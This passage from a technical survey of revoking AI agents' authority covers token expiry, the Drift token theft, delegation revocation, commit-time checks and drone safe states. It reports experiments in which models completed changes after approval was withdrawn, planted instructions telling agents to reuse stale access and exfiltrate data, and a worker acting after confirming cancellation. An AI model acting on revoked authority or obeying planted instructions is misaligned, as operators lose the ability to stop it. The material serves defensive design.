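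Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give each original source of authority its own epoch, so cancelling the workshop's tokens does not affect other customers' tokens. The issuer immediately stops granting authority under the old epoch, but each service may keep accepting old authority until it installs its own barrier. The system reports a completed shutdown only when every registered service has confirmed its barrier and accounted for outstanding work. If any confirmation is missing, the system reports the result as "indeterminate", no matter how long the operator waits.

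| Method | Longest shut-off time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime L | L | Constant renewals |
| Status query, with replies kept for C | C plus network and server delay | Frequent queries |
| List published every P and downloaded every F | P + F | Slow unless both intervals are short |
| Pushed notice | Delivery time, or the token's remaining life if the notice is lost | A connection to every supplier |
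| Epoch number | Time for the new number to arrive | New tokens for all honest agents |

### Ten thousand agents, one action a second

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each performs one action a second. With one-hour tokens, the issuer handles 10,000 ÷ 3,600, or about 3, renewals a second. An agent that renewed its token just before its authority was revoked can perform 3,600 more actions before the token expires. With five-minute tokens, the issuer handles about 33 renewals a second, and the agent can perform at most 300 more actions.

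| Arrangement | Requests to the issuer per second | Most actions per agent after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3 | 3,600 |
| Five-minute token | 33 | 300 |
| Status query, reply kept for one minute | 167 | 60 |
| Status query before every action | 10,000 | About 1 |

Before rounding, the two figures in each row multiply to 10,000, the number of actions the fleet performs each second, so cutting the remaining actions by a factor of twelve requires twelve times as many requests. Pushed notices avoid this trade-off because their number depends on how many tokens the company revokes, not on how much the agents do. The tokens still need a reasonably short lifetime in case a notice is lost.

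*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives the general limit on actions after revocation as the rate of actions multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the time the revocation takes to spread. If a revocation takes ten seconds to reach all the renewal servers, one of them might renew a five-minute token in that time. At one action per second, the system could then take up to 310 actions after the revocation instead of 300.

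For this fleet, five-minute tokens look like a good choice. An ordinary server can handle 33 renewals a second, and if an attacker took over every agent, the number of actions performed after revocation would fall from 36 million to 3 million. But if the company took a day to notice the attack, each agent would have performed 86,400 actions before anyone revoked its token.

### Limiting the number of uses

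South argues that time-based expiry suits fast agents poorly and suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. Suppose each token in the fleet permits 300 actions. At one action a second, an agent uses up a token in five minutes, so the issuer still handles 33 renewals a second.

At 100 requests a second, a thief could make 30,000 requests with a stolen token that expires after five minutes, but only 300 with one capped at 300 requests. However, a capped token with no expiry time could still work a year later if some of its requests remain unused. A token should therefore have both a request cap and an expiry time.

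Enforcing one cap across several suppliers, such as a single budget for a flight and a hotel, requires a shared counter. If that counter fails, all the agents stop.

The cap limits the number of requests but not the harm each one does. One request to export a customer database can do more harm than 300 requests for a price.

### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It used OAuth tokens to connect to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of these companies. Google was aware of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

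The Record reports that Salesloft, which owns Drift, found that the intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got in or why the tokens were there.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, and Cloudflare (2025), an internet company among the victims, give the following dates:

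| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known data theft from Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | Attacker reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 12 August | Attacker first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | Attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Data theft continues until at least this date |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
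| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attacker also had tokens for Drift's email connection |

Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the mass revocation. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Salesloft's notice of 20 August, in which the company said it had detected a security issue "today". If that is accurate, the tokens were revoked less than a day after the issue was detected, and almost all of the exposure came before detection.

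A shorter token lifetime would have made little difference. The stolen credentials included refresh tokens, so the attacker could probably renew the access tokens at will until 20 August. Even if renewal was impossible after that date, cutting the access tokens' lifetime from an hour to five minutes would have shortened the exposure window only from twelve days and an hour to twelve days and five minutes, or by about 0.3%.

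Fast detection might not have protected Cloudflare's data. The attacker explored the account for several days, but the final export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, less than the life of a five-minute token. The attacker ran it as a single bulk job, so a cap of a few hundred requests would probably not have stopped it. Allowing access to fewer records would have limited the loss.

The attacker was also searching the copied data for more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text of the support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. Revoking Drift's tokens on 20 August did not disable these. Cloudflare began its full investigation on 25 August, eight days after the export, replaced all 104 tokens, and found no suspicious use of them. Google also had to revoke the email tokens separately, after identifying the affected users.

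Salesloft's customers could have started such searches sooner if they had known about the theft. The notice of 20 August asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the existing tokens, but did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. Cloudflare first learned three days later that the revocation might concern its own data.

Cloudflare recommends alerts for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar places, which would shorten the time taken to detect a theft. It also recommends accepting connections only from approved network addresses. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's account from rented cloud servers, so this restriction would probably have blocked the stolen token even if nobody had detected the theft.

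### Revoking authority that agents have passed on

In the earlier travel example, the travel service can cancel the planning agent's macaroon and the booking agent's narrower one together by refusing any macaroon that begins with "Token 8f31". To cancel only the booking agent's macaroon, the service must be able to tell it apart, so the planning agent should add a unique number to each macaroon it passes on.

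This is manageable because a single service checks every copy. It becomes much harder if many companies check tokens offline, using only the issuer's public key. The issuer may then not know which companies will see a token that an agent has passed on. South calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved, since a user who cancels the first agent's access has no clear way to inform everyone further down the chain. Exchanging tokens through a central authorisation server simplifies revocation but delays each delegation.

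Expiry still works offline, provided that no token outlasts the one it came from. Suppose tokens last five minutes and each holder can issue a new one that also lasts five minutes. If the user revokes the first token just after its renewal, its holder can still issue a second just before the first expires, the second holder can issue a third, and so on. With four levels of tokens, shut-off can take up to twenty minutes. If every new token must expire no later than its parent, shut-off takes at most five minutes, however many levels there are.

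Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" for tokens that services check purely offline. They therefore propose that services check online whether each token in the chain is still valid. If a user withdraws the planning agent's authority, a hotel that receives a request from a booking agent will find that the planning agent's token is no longer valid and refuse the request. The user can therefore stop the whole trip, but the checks add network traffic before each booking.

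### Cutting one branch with VERA

Stopping every agent below a withdrawn delegation can stop too many. Suppose the workshop manager authorises a purchasing agent and a repair-planning agent, and both authorise the same stock-checking agent. The stock-checking agent authorises a delivery agent that belongs to a courier company. The manager then withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation to the stock-checking agent.

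Suppose a workshop's stock-checking agent receives authority through two delegations, one of them from a repair-planning agent, and passes that authority to a courier's delivery agent. If the other delegation is revoked, a system that cancels everything below it stops both the stock-checking and delivery agents, although both still have authority through the repair-planning agent. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, could occur if the repair-planning agent had never authorised the stock-checking agent. Both agents should then stop, but a system that covers only the workshop's own software would leave the courier's delivery agent running.

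VERA identifies exactly the agents that have lost their last route to a trusted source of authority. Let G be the full set of delegations and reach(G) the set of agents that some unbroken chain connects to a trusted source. After someone withdraws delegation e, the agents to stop are

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where the minus sign means "leaving out". In the example, the stock-checking and delivery agents are in both sets, so nobody stops. Without the repair-planning agent's delegation, they are only in the first set, so both stop.

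If the manager withdraws both delegations to the stock-checking agent at once, the software has to remove both before it recalculates which agents still have authority. If it checks each withdrawal separately against the original records, it finds the other route intact both times, and no agent loses its authority. Liu and colleagues tested almost 40,000 sets of simultaneous withdrawals on randomly generated networks, and this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of them.

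The companies that receive a revocation may not trust the sender's calculation, and they may have no central service to ask. VERA therefore sends evidence with it:

- For each agent that keeps its authority, the evidence includes one complete chain of signed delegations back to a trusted source.
- For each agent that loses its authority, it includes a signed list of every delegation that agent had accepted. The verifier checks that each one has been withdrawn or comes from another agent that is also losing its authority.
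- A signed list of all the authorised agents lets the verifier confirm that nobody is missing from the other two groups.

Without the second list, a dishonest sender could hide the repair-planning agent's delegation and make the stock-checking agent appear to have lost all its authority.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one other agent. They also tested 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent still had authority through another route. VERA kept the agent running in all 320, while cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it in all 320. This result follows from the definitions, because the researchers used VERA's own formula to decide which agents should stop. In the security tests, which are more informative, VERA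 rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation.

The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the figures don't show how often real companies share agents this way. Checking the evidence for 2,000 agents took just under half a second, but a verifier does this once per revocation, not before every action.

VERA assumes that any one route is enough, so it doesn't fit a rule that requires two managers to approve. It also doesn't deliver the revocation. A courier company will keep accepting the delivery agent until it receives the notice, so VERA needs one of the delivery methods described earlier and has the same shut-off time as that method.

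An agent that still has authority from another source must also stop using the cancelled authority. Zhu and Wang point out that a shared agent could otherwise use its permission from the repair-planning agent to continue the purchasing agent's work. Their design requires the agent to switch explicitly to authority that is valid without the cancelled source. Cancelling the token may still not stop work that a service has already accepted. If someone has taken over the stock-checking agent itself, the manager should cancel all of its authority, including any it holds through other routes.

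### When the status service can't be reached

A supplier that relies on status queries needs a rule for whether to accept or refuse a token when a query gets no answer. Under Richer's standard, the authorisation server should report a token as inactive if it lacks the information to determine the token's state, but the standard doesn't specify what the supplier should do if the server doesn't respond.

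When a supplier cannot reach the status service to check whether a token has been revoked, it can either accept or refuse the token. Accepting it keeps honest agents working, but a thief who can block the supplier's queries can keep using a revoked token until it expires. Refusing it prevents this, but makes every agent depend on the status service. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and an attacker who wants to stop a workshop's orders can attack the status service instead of the supplier.

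A grace period limits both problems. The supplier could accept a token for up to ten minutes after its last successful check. A thief who blocks the checks gains at most ten minutes, and honest agents can work through a short outage. The supplier should still refuse a token it has never successfully checked.

The rule can also vary with the action. If the status service is down, a supplier might let the purchasing agent look up prices, hold small orders until the service returns, and refuse anything expensive. Wrongly accepting a price lookup does little harm, and delaying an order for bearings usually does less harm than accepting a fraudulent one.

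With short-lived tokens, agents still depend on the issuer, but at each renewal instead of each use. If the issuer of the 10,000 agents' tokens fails for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token stops before the outage ends. With one-hour tokens that expire at evenly spread times, only about one agent in six stops. Agents can reduce the risk by renewing early. An agent that renews its one-hour token after thirty minutes always has at least half an hour left when an outage begins, but the issuer handles twice as many renewals.

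Subramanian and Sengupta think relying on an online check is acceptable in most cases because network access is so widespread. This is reasonable for a purchasing agent, which needs a network to order anything, but it does not work for a drone that loses its radio link in flight.

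## Revocation after work has begun

Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent orders a €380 motor at 11:58 and the manager revokes the agent's token at noon. The motor may still arrive, even if the supplier learns of the revocation within a second. The supplier checked the token at 11:58, accepted the order and put it in a queue, and the warehouse software that processes the queue may never check the token again. Shortening the exposure window doesn't help, because the token was valid when the supplier accepted the order.

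Authority can outlast a token in other ways too. The agent may have scheduled a second order for Friday, reserved stock, or passed part of the job to another agent that has its own token. Zhu and Wang use "carrier" for anything that keeps authority usable in this way, including tasks, messages, timers, reservations and credentials.

In a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. For the workshop, that works out roughly as follows:

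| State of the work at noon | Effect of revoking the token | What else the manager needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has chosen a motor but sent nothing | The supplier refuses the order | Nothing |
| The supplier has queued the order | None, unless the supplier checks again | The supplier's cooperation in cancelling |
| The order timed out and nobody knows the result | Blocks a second attempt | An answer from the supplier about the first |
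| The motor has left the warehouse | None | A return and a refund |
| The agent has sent the supplier a customer's address | None | No remedy, since the supplier already knows it |

### Cancelling a task

The manager might also cancel the work by pressing a stop button. Cancellation is a request that a program stop working, while revocation withdraws the program's permission. A program can keep its permission after a cancellation or keep working after a revocation.

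The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects them to each other, both treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. A reply confirming the request does not show that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a remote service. The controller then receives a successful cancellation reply, revokes the token and sees the local program exit, but another program picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

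In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), Khan found that stop functions in common agent frameworks did not always prevent pending effects, although the problem seldom appears when current models do ordinary tasks.

### The commit point

The commit point is the last moment when a system can withhold an action. For a drone delivering a parcel, this is just before the latch opens, and for a software release, just before the repository records the new version. A revocation that arrives after that point can only affect the next action.

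Many systems check authority well before they act. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release, after which the owner revokes the only approval. The software, its destination and its specification are unchanged, so a service that checks only for changes to these will still publish the release. Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use", because the facts change between the check and the action.

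Checking approval later shortens the time in which a withdrawal can be missed, but doesn't eliminate it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a program checked with the approval service again just before changing a record held by a different service. This check caught every approval that the owner had already withdrawn, but when the owner withdrew approval just after the check, the change went through in all 15 runs.

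To close the gap between checking an approval and acting on it, the service has to do both in one indivisible step. A database can do this by locking the approval, checking it, making the change and releasing the lock. A revocation that arrives while the approval is locked has to wait, so every revocation takes effect either before the check or after the action. This is straightforward if one database holds both the approval and the record being changed.

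### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro calls the proposed remedy commit-time authorisation. It requires up to five kinds of evidence at the commit point:

| Evidence | What it shows | Example for the €380 motor |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers exactly this action | The manager approved this purchase and has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The motor's specification is the version the manager read |
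| Dependency | Any step that must come first is finished | The accountant has confirmed the budget |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The model, quantity, price and delivery address are the approved ones |
| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | The manager has not cancelled the part of the job that sent it |

Every action needs a grant and a binding. The policy for that kind of action determines whether it also needs the other three. Each piece of evidence comes from whoever is responsible for the fact, such as the approval service for an approval or the supplier for a specification. The agent can refer to this evidence but can't create or alter it.

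A full set of evidence for one action is called a justification. The service may act if

there is one justification in which every required piece of evidence is valid now.

If the manager and the workshop's owner each approved buying the motor and the manager then withdraws approval, the purchase can still go ahead on the owner's approval if the owner's justification is complete. The rule therefore does not stop work that someone else has properly authorised.

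### An approval that nobody gave

A slightly different rule looks just as safe: for every required piece of evidence, there is some justification in which it is valid now. Santos-Grueiro shows why this fails with an agent that wants to edit a ticket, a record in a system for tracking requests:

1. The owner gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket, which is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
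3. The owner gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8.
4. The owner revokes approval 4 but leaves approval 3 in place.

| | Still live? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A service that checks the two columns separately finds a live approval in the first row and the current version in the second, and makes the change. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, but the owner has no live approval for changing version 8. Commit-time authorisation prevents this by labelling each piece of evidence with the name of the justification it belongs to. The service compares the names and refuses the change if they differ. A test system made the unapproved change when Santos-Grueiro removed this comparison, and refused it once the comparison was restored.

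This mistake appears only in constructed cases, so nobody knows how often it occurs in real systems. A computer-checked proof shows that the full rule prevents it if issuers are honest and never reuse a justification's name. The proof also assumes complete mediation, and it includes a counterexample in which a write bypasses the check and goes through without authority.

### Seventeen fixed flaws

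To see whether such failures happen in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for the AI agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed the flaws in all 17.

In 12 of them, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but hid its arguments, which determine what the command does. Claude Code could load a different version of a plugin than the user had approved.

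In the other five, the approval remained valid after something changed. OpenClaw would run an approved script even if someone had since rewritten it. It would also run a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy that had allowed it.

That last case comes closest to a revocation, but the user did not withdraw the approval itself in any of the 17, so the advisories mostly support checking the binding and the premises. A 2024 advisory that Santos-Grueiro cites, which is not among the 17, describes a clearer failure of revocation. It reports that Jenkins, a program that builds and releases software, could rerun a script after someone had revoked the script's approval.

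Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they can't show how common such flaws are across agent products. In 14 cases, the missing check is one that the proposed remedy, commit-time authorisation, always requires. In the other three, including the rewritten script, commit-time authorisation would have worked only if the policy writer had listed the relevant fact as a premise.

### Telling the model

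An agent could stop when it knows its approval is no longer valid. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved changing records in online services. The models had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

In some runs the model received no signal. In others it received a factual notice, or it had a tool for looking up the current status. The service itself did not enforce the rule. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority, out of 36 runs unless stated otherwise:

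| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's filter against cyber misuse, which also catches harmless security work, refused many of the requests.

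The first column overstates the models' failures because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the model had no way to discover the change, and any completed task counted as unauthorised. In the other 14, the model could have found out by rereading the record, but GPT still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9.

A notice nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, the one model that regularly used it.

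Notices can also arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions after a notice, the model had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it. A model that always obeys notices could still complete an unauthorised change this way, so the service still has to check authority at the commit point.

When the service enforced the rule, it made no unauthorised changes, which was inevitable because the scoring applied the same rule. The models' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. Each model had 42 runs with enforcement in which it could still finish legitimately, for example by reading the new version and asking again. GPT finished legitimately in 30 of these, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

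Ordinary tests of agents can miss unauthorised actions. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models completed all three tasks anyway and scored full marks, because the benchmark checks only the final contents of the database.

### Publishing code after approval has gone

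A second experiment used OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. The agent had to fix an old bug in Requests, a Python library, then test the fix and publish it. A release service outside the agent's reach held two approvals, one for production (the version customers use) and one for staging (a trial copy). After the agent had read the production approval, the service revoked it without notifying the agent.

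GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did two such tasks twice, for 12 runs under each condition. When the release service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, all 12 revoked changes reached production. When it also checked the approval in the same step as publication, no revoked changes did. It still published all 12 changes in the runs without a revocation.

After a refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. Publishing to staging was legitimate because staging had its own approval and the instructions named it as the fallback. No agent looked up the status before its first attempt to publish. All the published code, including the 12 unauthorised changes, passed its tests, so testing would not have revealed the problem.

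A release service that doesn't check approvals will publish without them, so the 12 out of 12 result mainly shows that the agents didn't check for themselves. The experiment used only two bug fixes, so it can't show how often agents would fail to check elsewhere. The Qwen and Gemma results add little evidence, because those models rarely managed to publish anything even with a valid approval.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In a test with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, each of the five models sent two changes to a ticket together after a person had approved both at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so under the test's policy the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain on its own made the second change in all five cases, but with the added check the service refused it each time.

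### Approvals held by another service

If the workshop's approval service and the supplier's ordering service use different databases, a single lock can't cover both, so the supplier can't prevent the workshop's approval record from changing while it accepts an order.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval service checks the approval and issues a short-lived permit for that exact action, which works once. The supplier uses up the permit in the same step as accepting the order. If the permit lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the supplier can use it for at most

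τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues it. With a one-second permit and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, that comes to 1.01 seconds.

If the owner revokes an approval while a permit is still running, the permit stays valid. In a test with artificial clock ticks, the approval service issued a permit at tick 10 that ran until tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, and the permit still worked at tick 12.

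A very short permit reduces this risk but may expire before anyone can use it. When 16 workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost none finished before their 100-millisecond permits expired. With one-second permits, nearly 99% finished in time if each worker changed a different record. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded however long the permits lasted, because its change made the version named in the other permits out of date.

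The added delay is small. COMMITGATE, the program that selects a complete justification, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and less than a millisecond on average to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These increases are relative to a simpler program that made the same checks and also used reservations, so a service that now checks nothing at the commit point would see a larger increase.

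Others may find the design harder to implement correctly. Santos-Grueiro notes that a rival paper by Shu tested a reimplementation and reported that 44.5% of commits were invalid. Shu's version used a different policy and a different final check, so the invalid commits may be due more to those changes than to the original design.

### Authority that ends with a subtask

Commit-time authorisation needs someone to withdraw an approval or change a fact. Often nobody does, because the agent has only finished the part of the job that needed the access. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) introduced PORTICO, which withdraws access automatically when that part is done.

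PORTICO sits between a coding agent and its tools. A written contract lists the files the agent may use from the start, those it may request later, and the events that end each temporary grant. In the paper's main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with access to the main file and its test.
2. It asks for access to a second file, which the contract allows on request. PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and for reading or writing.
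3. The agent edits the second file.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. They pass, so it cancels the handle.
5. The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

The agent can't extend or end a grant by reporting that it has finished. PORTICO acts only on trusted events, such as a test it ran itself or a decision by a logged-in person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO blocked the read in all ten runs and the other system allowed it in all ten.

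The second reading did no harm in itself. In six further cases, a scripted agent tried to write to a file through an old handle. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the comparison system allowed them all. The results were the same in six cases where an AI model received a planted instruction to reuse old access, including to send data over the network.

The comparison system had no way to withdraw access, so these results confirm that PORTICO works as designed but give little evidence of how often agents misuse old access. The paper treats repeated runs as a check on reproducibility, not as independent samples. A third system offered the model a broader set of actions but checked handles just before each one. It also blocked all six planted instructions, so the check seems to provide the protection, whether or not the model can still see the action.

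Withdrawing access early can prevent an agent from finishing its task. On a set of coding tasks that often required extra files, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools and files. On real code repositories, it completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some grants ended before the agent had finished using them, and the agent did not always request access again.

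PORTICO's tests also covered only one request at a time. If an agent sends several at once, PORTICO may permit a call just before the grant ends, and the call may take effect just afterwards. Santos-Grueiro says that such a system must either delay the end of the grant or check the handle again immediately before the effect. PORTICO therefore needs a check at the commit point too. It also does not cover commands that bypass it. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which often have a general-purpose command line.

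### Can the old authority still cause anything?

Checks at the commit point stop individual actions, but a manager who has shut down an agent may also want to know whether anything it started could still lead to a purchase. Zhu and Wang designed a test for this in September 2026.

The test builds on an epoch system in which the issuer stops granting authority from one source and each service installs a barrier against that authority. The services must then account for every carrier of that authority, including anything they accepted before installing the barrier.

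Separate reports from each service can miss a message in transit. For example, the ordering service may report an empty outgoing queue just after sending an order, and the warehouse may report an empty incoming queue just before the order arrives. The test therefore matches each message sent with a record that the receiver accepted it, rejected it or let it expire. Comparing only the totals could hide two different errors that cancel out.

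There are three possible verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has its barrier, and every carrier and message is accounted for. The old authority can't cause any new action at the listed services.
- **Not quiescent:** there is evidence of something still live, such as an open reservation or an undelivered message.
- **Indeterminate:** nothing live has turned up, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

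Agents with authority from another source, such as the workshop's stock-checking agent, can still be working when the verdict is quiescent.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on a local simulation, and all 17 gave the expected result. Seven of them used a worker program that had already scheduled an action. The worker confirmed that it had received a cancellation, then attempted the action anyway:

| Control in place | Cases | Late action |
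|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Issuer stops granting authority, but the service has no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Issuer stops granting authority, and the service has a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Same, after a restart or with a program using out-of-date records | 2 | Refused in both |

The worker behaved the same way each time, so the barrier explains the difference. The other ten cases included missing evidence, unfinished work and messages that no service had registered. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

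The researchers chose the seventeen cases to test particular rules, not to estimate a failure rate, so the small number is less of a limitation than the absence of any real supplier, bank or cloud service. The "actions" were entries in a local file, and the services were only labels.

The guarantee also depends on a complete list of services. If the agent opened an account with a supplier that isn't on the list, the test could return "quiescent" while an order there was still pending. If a listed supplier offers no barrier and no way to see unfinished work, the result may stay indeterminate permanently. Zhu and Wang prove that no test can avoid this, because a supplier with a delayed order can look the same from outside as one without. Any test that returned "quiescent" for the supplier without a delayed order would also return it, wrongly, for the supplier with one.

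Zhou and Zhang point out that some services can cancel a submitted request, recognise a duplicate and report whether a request went through, while others can do only some of these. For now, a manager who uses several outside suppliers should probably expect an "indeterminate" result fairly often.

### Unknown results and permanent effects

Suppose the agent orders the €380 motor, the connection fails before the supplier replies, and the manager then revokes the token. The revocation blocks another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of the request and its unknown result until the supplier can confirm whether the order went through. Until then, the workshop should treat the €380 as spent. If it returns the money to the budget too early, a replacement agent might buy a second motor. But if the supplier never replies, the money could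 stay reserved indefinitely.

Numbering each order lets a supplier recognise an exact repeat, but an AI agent may not repeat an order exactly. After a timeout, it might choose a similar motor from the other supplier or split the order in two. The new orders have new numbers, so neither supplier can tell that they replace the old one. The workshop can detect the duplication only if it keeps its own record of the job, such as "one motor for the grinder", and counts every attempt to fill it.

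Some effects can be partly repaired. The supplier can take back the motor and refund the money, but the refund is a new transaction that needs its own authority. Zhu and Wang's test records actions that a service accepted before its barrier but doesn't reverse them.

Other effects are permanent. As Zhou and Zhang note, a refund can't undo an unauthorised disclosure. If the agent has emailed a customer list to the wrong company, revoking its access only prevents further emails. For such actions, the designer can put a delay before the commit point. A mail service might hold messages with attachments for ten minutes and check the agent's authority again before sending them. This gives the manager ten minutes to stop a message by revoking the agent's access, but legitimate messages with attachments also arrive ten minutes late.

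## What the system does when contact or authority is lost

If the workshop's purchasing agent loses its authority, it can stop ordering, and the usual result is a late delivery. A drone in flight, however, has to hover, land or fall. Its designer therefore chooses in advance a safe state, the behaviour the drone defaults to when it has no valid command or authority.

Lost contact and lost authority often call for different behaviour. If a drone's radio fails halfway through a delivery, the operator probably still wants the parcel to arrive, but if the operator has revoked the delivery, the drone should not complete it. A drone that receives nothing can't distinguish the two cases, because an attacker may have jammed the revocation, so its safe state has to be acceptable in both.

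### Why stopping is not always safe

| Fallback | Drone in flight | Car on a motorway | Satellite in low orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Hovers until the battery runs low, or lands on whatever is below | Stands still in fast traffic | Can stop its work but not its motion |
| Continue the last task | May deliver a parcel that the operator has cancelled | Can reach a safer place to stop | Follows its stored schedule, which gradually goes out of date |
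| Return home | Needs enough charge and a reliable position | Usually too far, so the next exit has to do | Has no home to return to |
| Hand over to a local operator | Needs someone nearby with a key the drone accepts | Needs a person in the driver's seat who is awake and ready | Needs another ground station with the right keys |

A car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car behind covers 100 metres in just over three seconds. It is usually safer to keep driving for a minute and stop on the hard shoulder.

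A satellite that switched everything off might never work again, because it could no longer point its solar panels at the Sun or receive commands. Satellites therefore usually have a safe mode that shuts down the instruments, keeps the batteries charged and leaves the radio receiver on.

The fallback also needs its own authority. If the drone's verifier blocked every movement once a token expired, it would block the flight home too. The operator should authorise the return before take-off, with a fixed route and landing place, and that permission should outlast the flight.

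### Leases and heartbeats

If the ground station's regular heartbeat signals stop, that shows only that the drone has lost contact. A lease is authority that lapses unless the issuer renews it, so if the lease runs out, the drone must also give up its task.

As with short-lived tokens, the operator revokes a lease by not renewing it. The drone then enters its safe state even if no message can reach it. Each renewal has to be signed and fresh. Otherwise, an attacker could jam the operator's signal and keep the old task going with forged or recorded renewals. The unsigned heartbeats that PX4 accepts would not be enough.

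A short lease limits what the drone can do after a revocation, but it also lapses more often by accident. Suppose the ground station sends a renewal every 10 seconds and one in ten gets lost at random. A lease that lapses after three missed renewals in a row would lapse by accident about once every three hours of flight, compared with about once every 3,000 hours for one that lapses after six. The longer lease lasts 60 seconds instead of 30, so the drone could fly twice as far on revoked authority. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, for example when the drone passes behind a building, so accidental lapses would be more common than these figures suggest.

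The right lease length also depends on normal gaps in contact. *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry* (Savchenko, 2026) puts a typical ground contact with a low-orbit satellite at 5 to 15 minutes. A one-minute lease would lapse after every pass, so a satellite's lease has to last hours or days.

### Jamming as forced expiry

An attacker without a key can't forge a lease renewal but can block a real one. If a drone's lease lapses after 60 seconds, a minute of continuous jamming puts the drone into its safe state at a time and place the attacker chooses.

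The choice of safe state determines what an attacker gains by jamming the link. If a delivery drone lands wherever it loses contact, a thief can jam it over an empty field and collect the parcel. If it returns to the depot, the thief gets nothing and the customer waits, unless someone is also sending the drone false GPS signals.

Without a lease, a jammed drone continues its task, and the operator can't stop it. The designer has to decide whether it is worse for a jammer to be able to stop the machine or to keep its owner from stopping it. A supplier that can't reach a token's status service faces much the same choice. For a parcel drone with a safe route home, a lease is probably better. For a car in fast traffic, a lapse should start a gradual exit from the road rather than an emergency stop.

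### AI chips that need a licence to run

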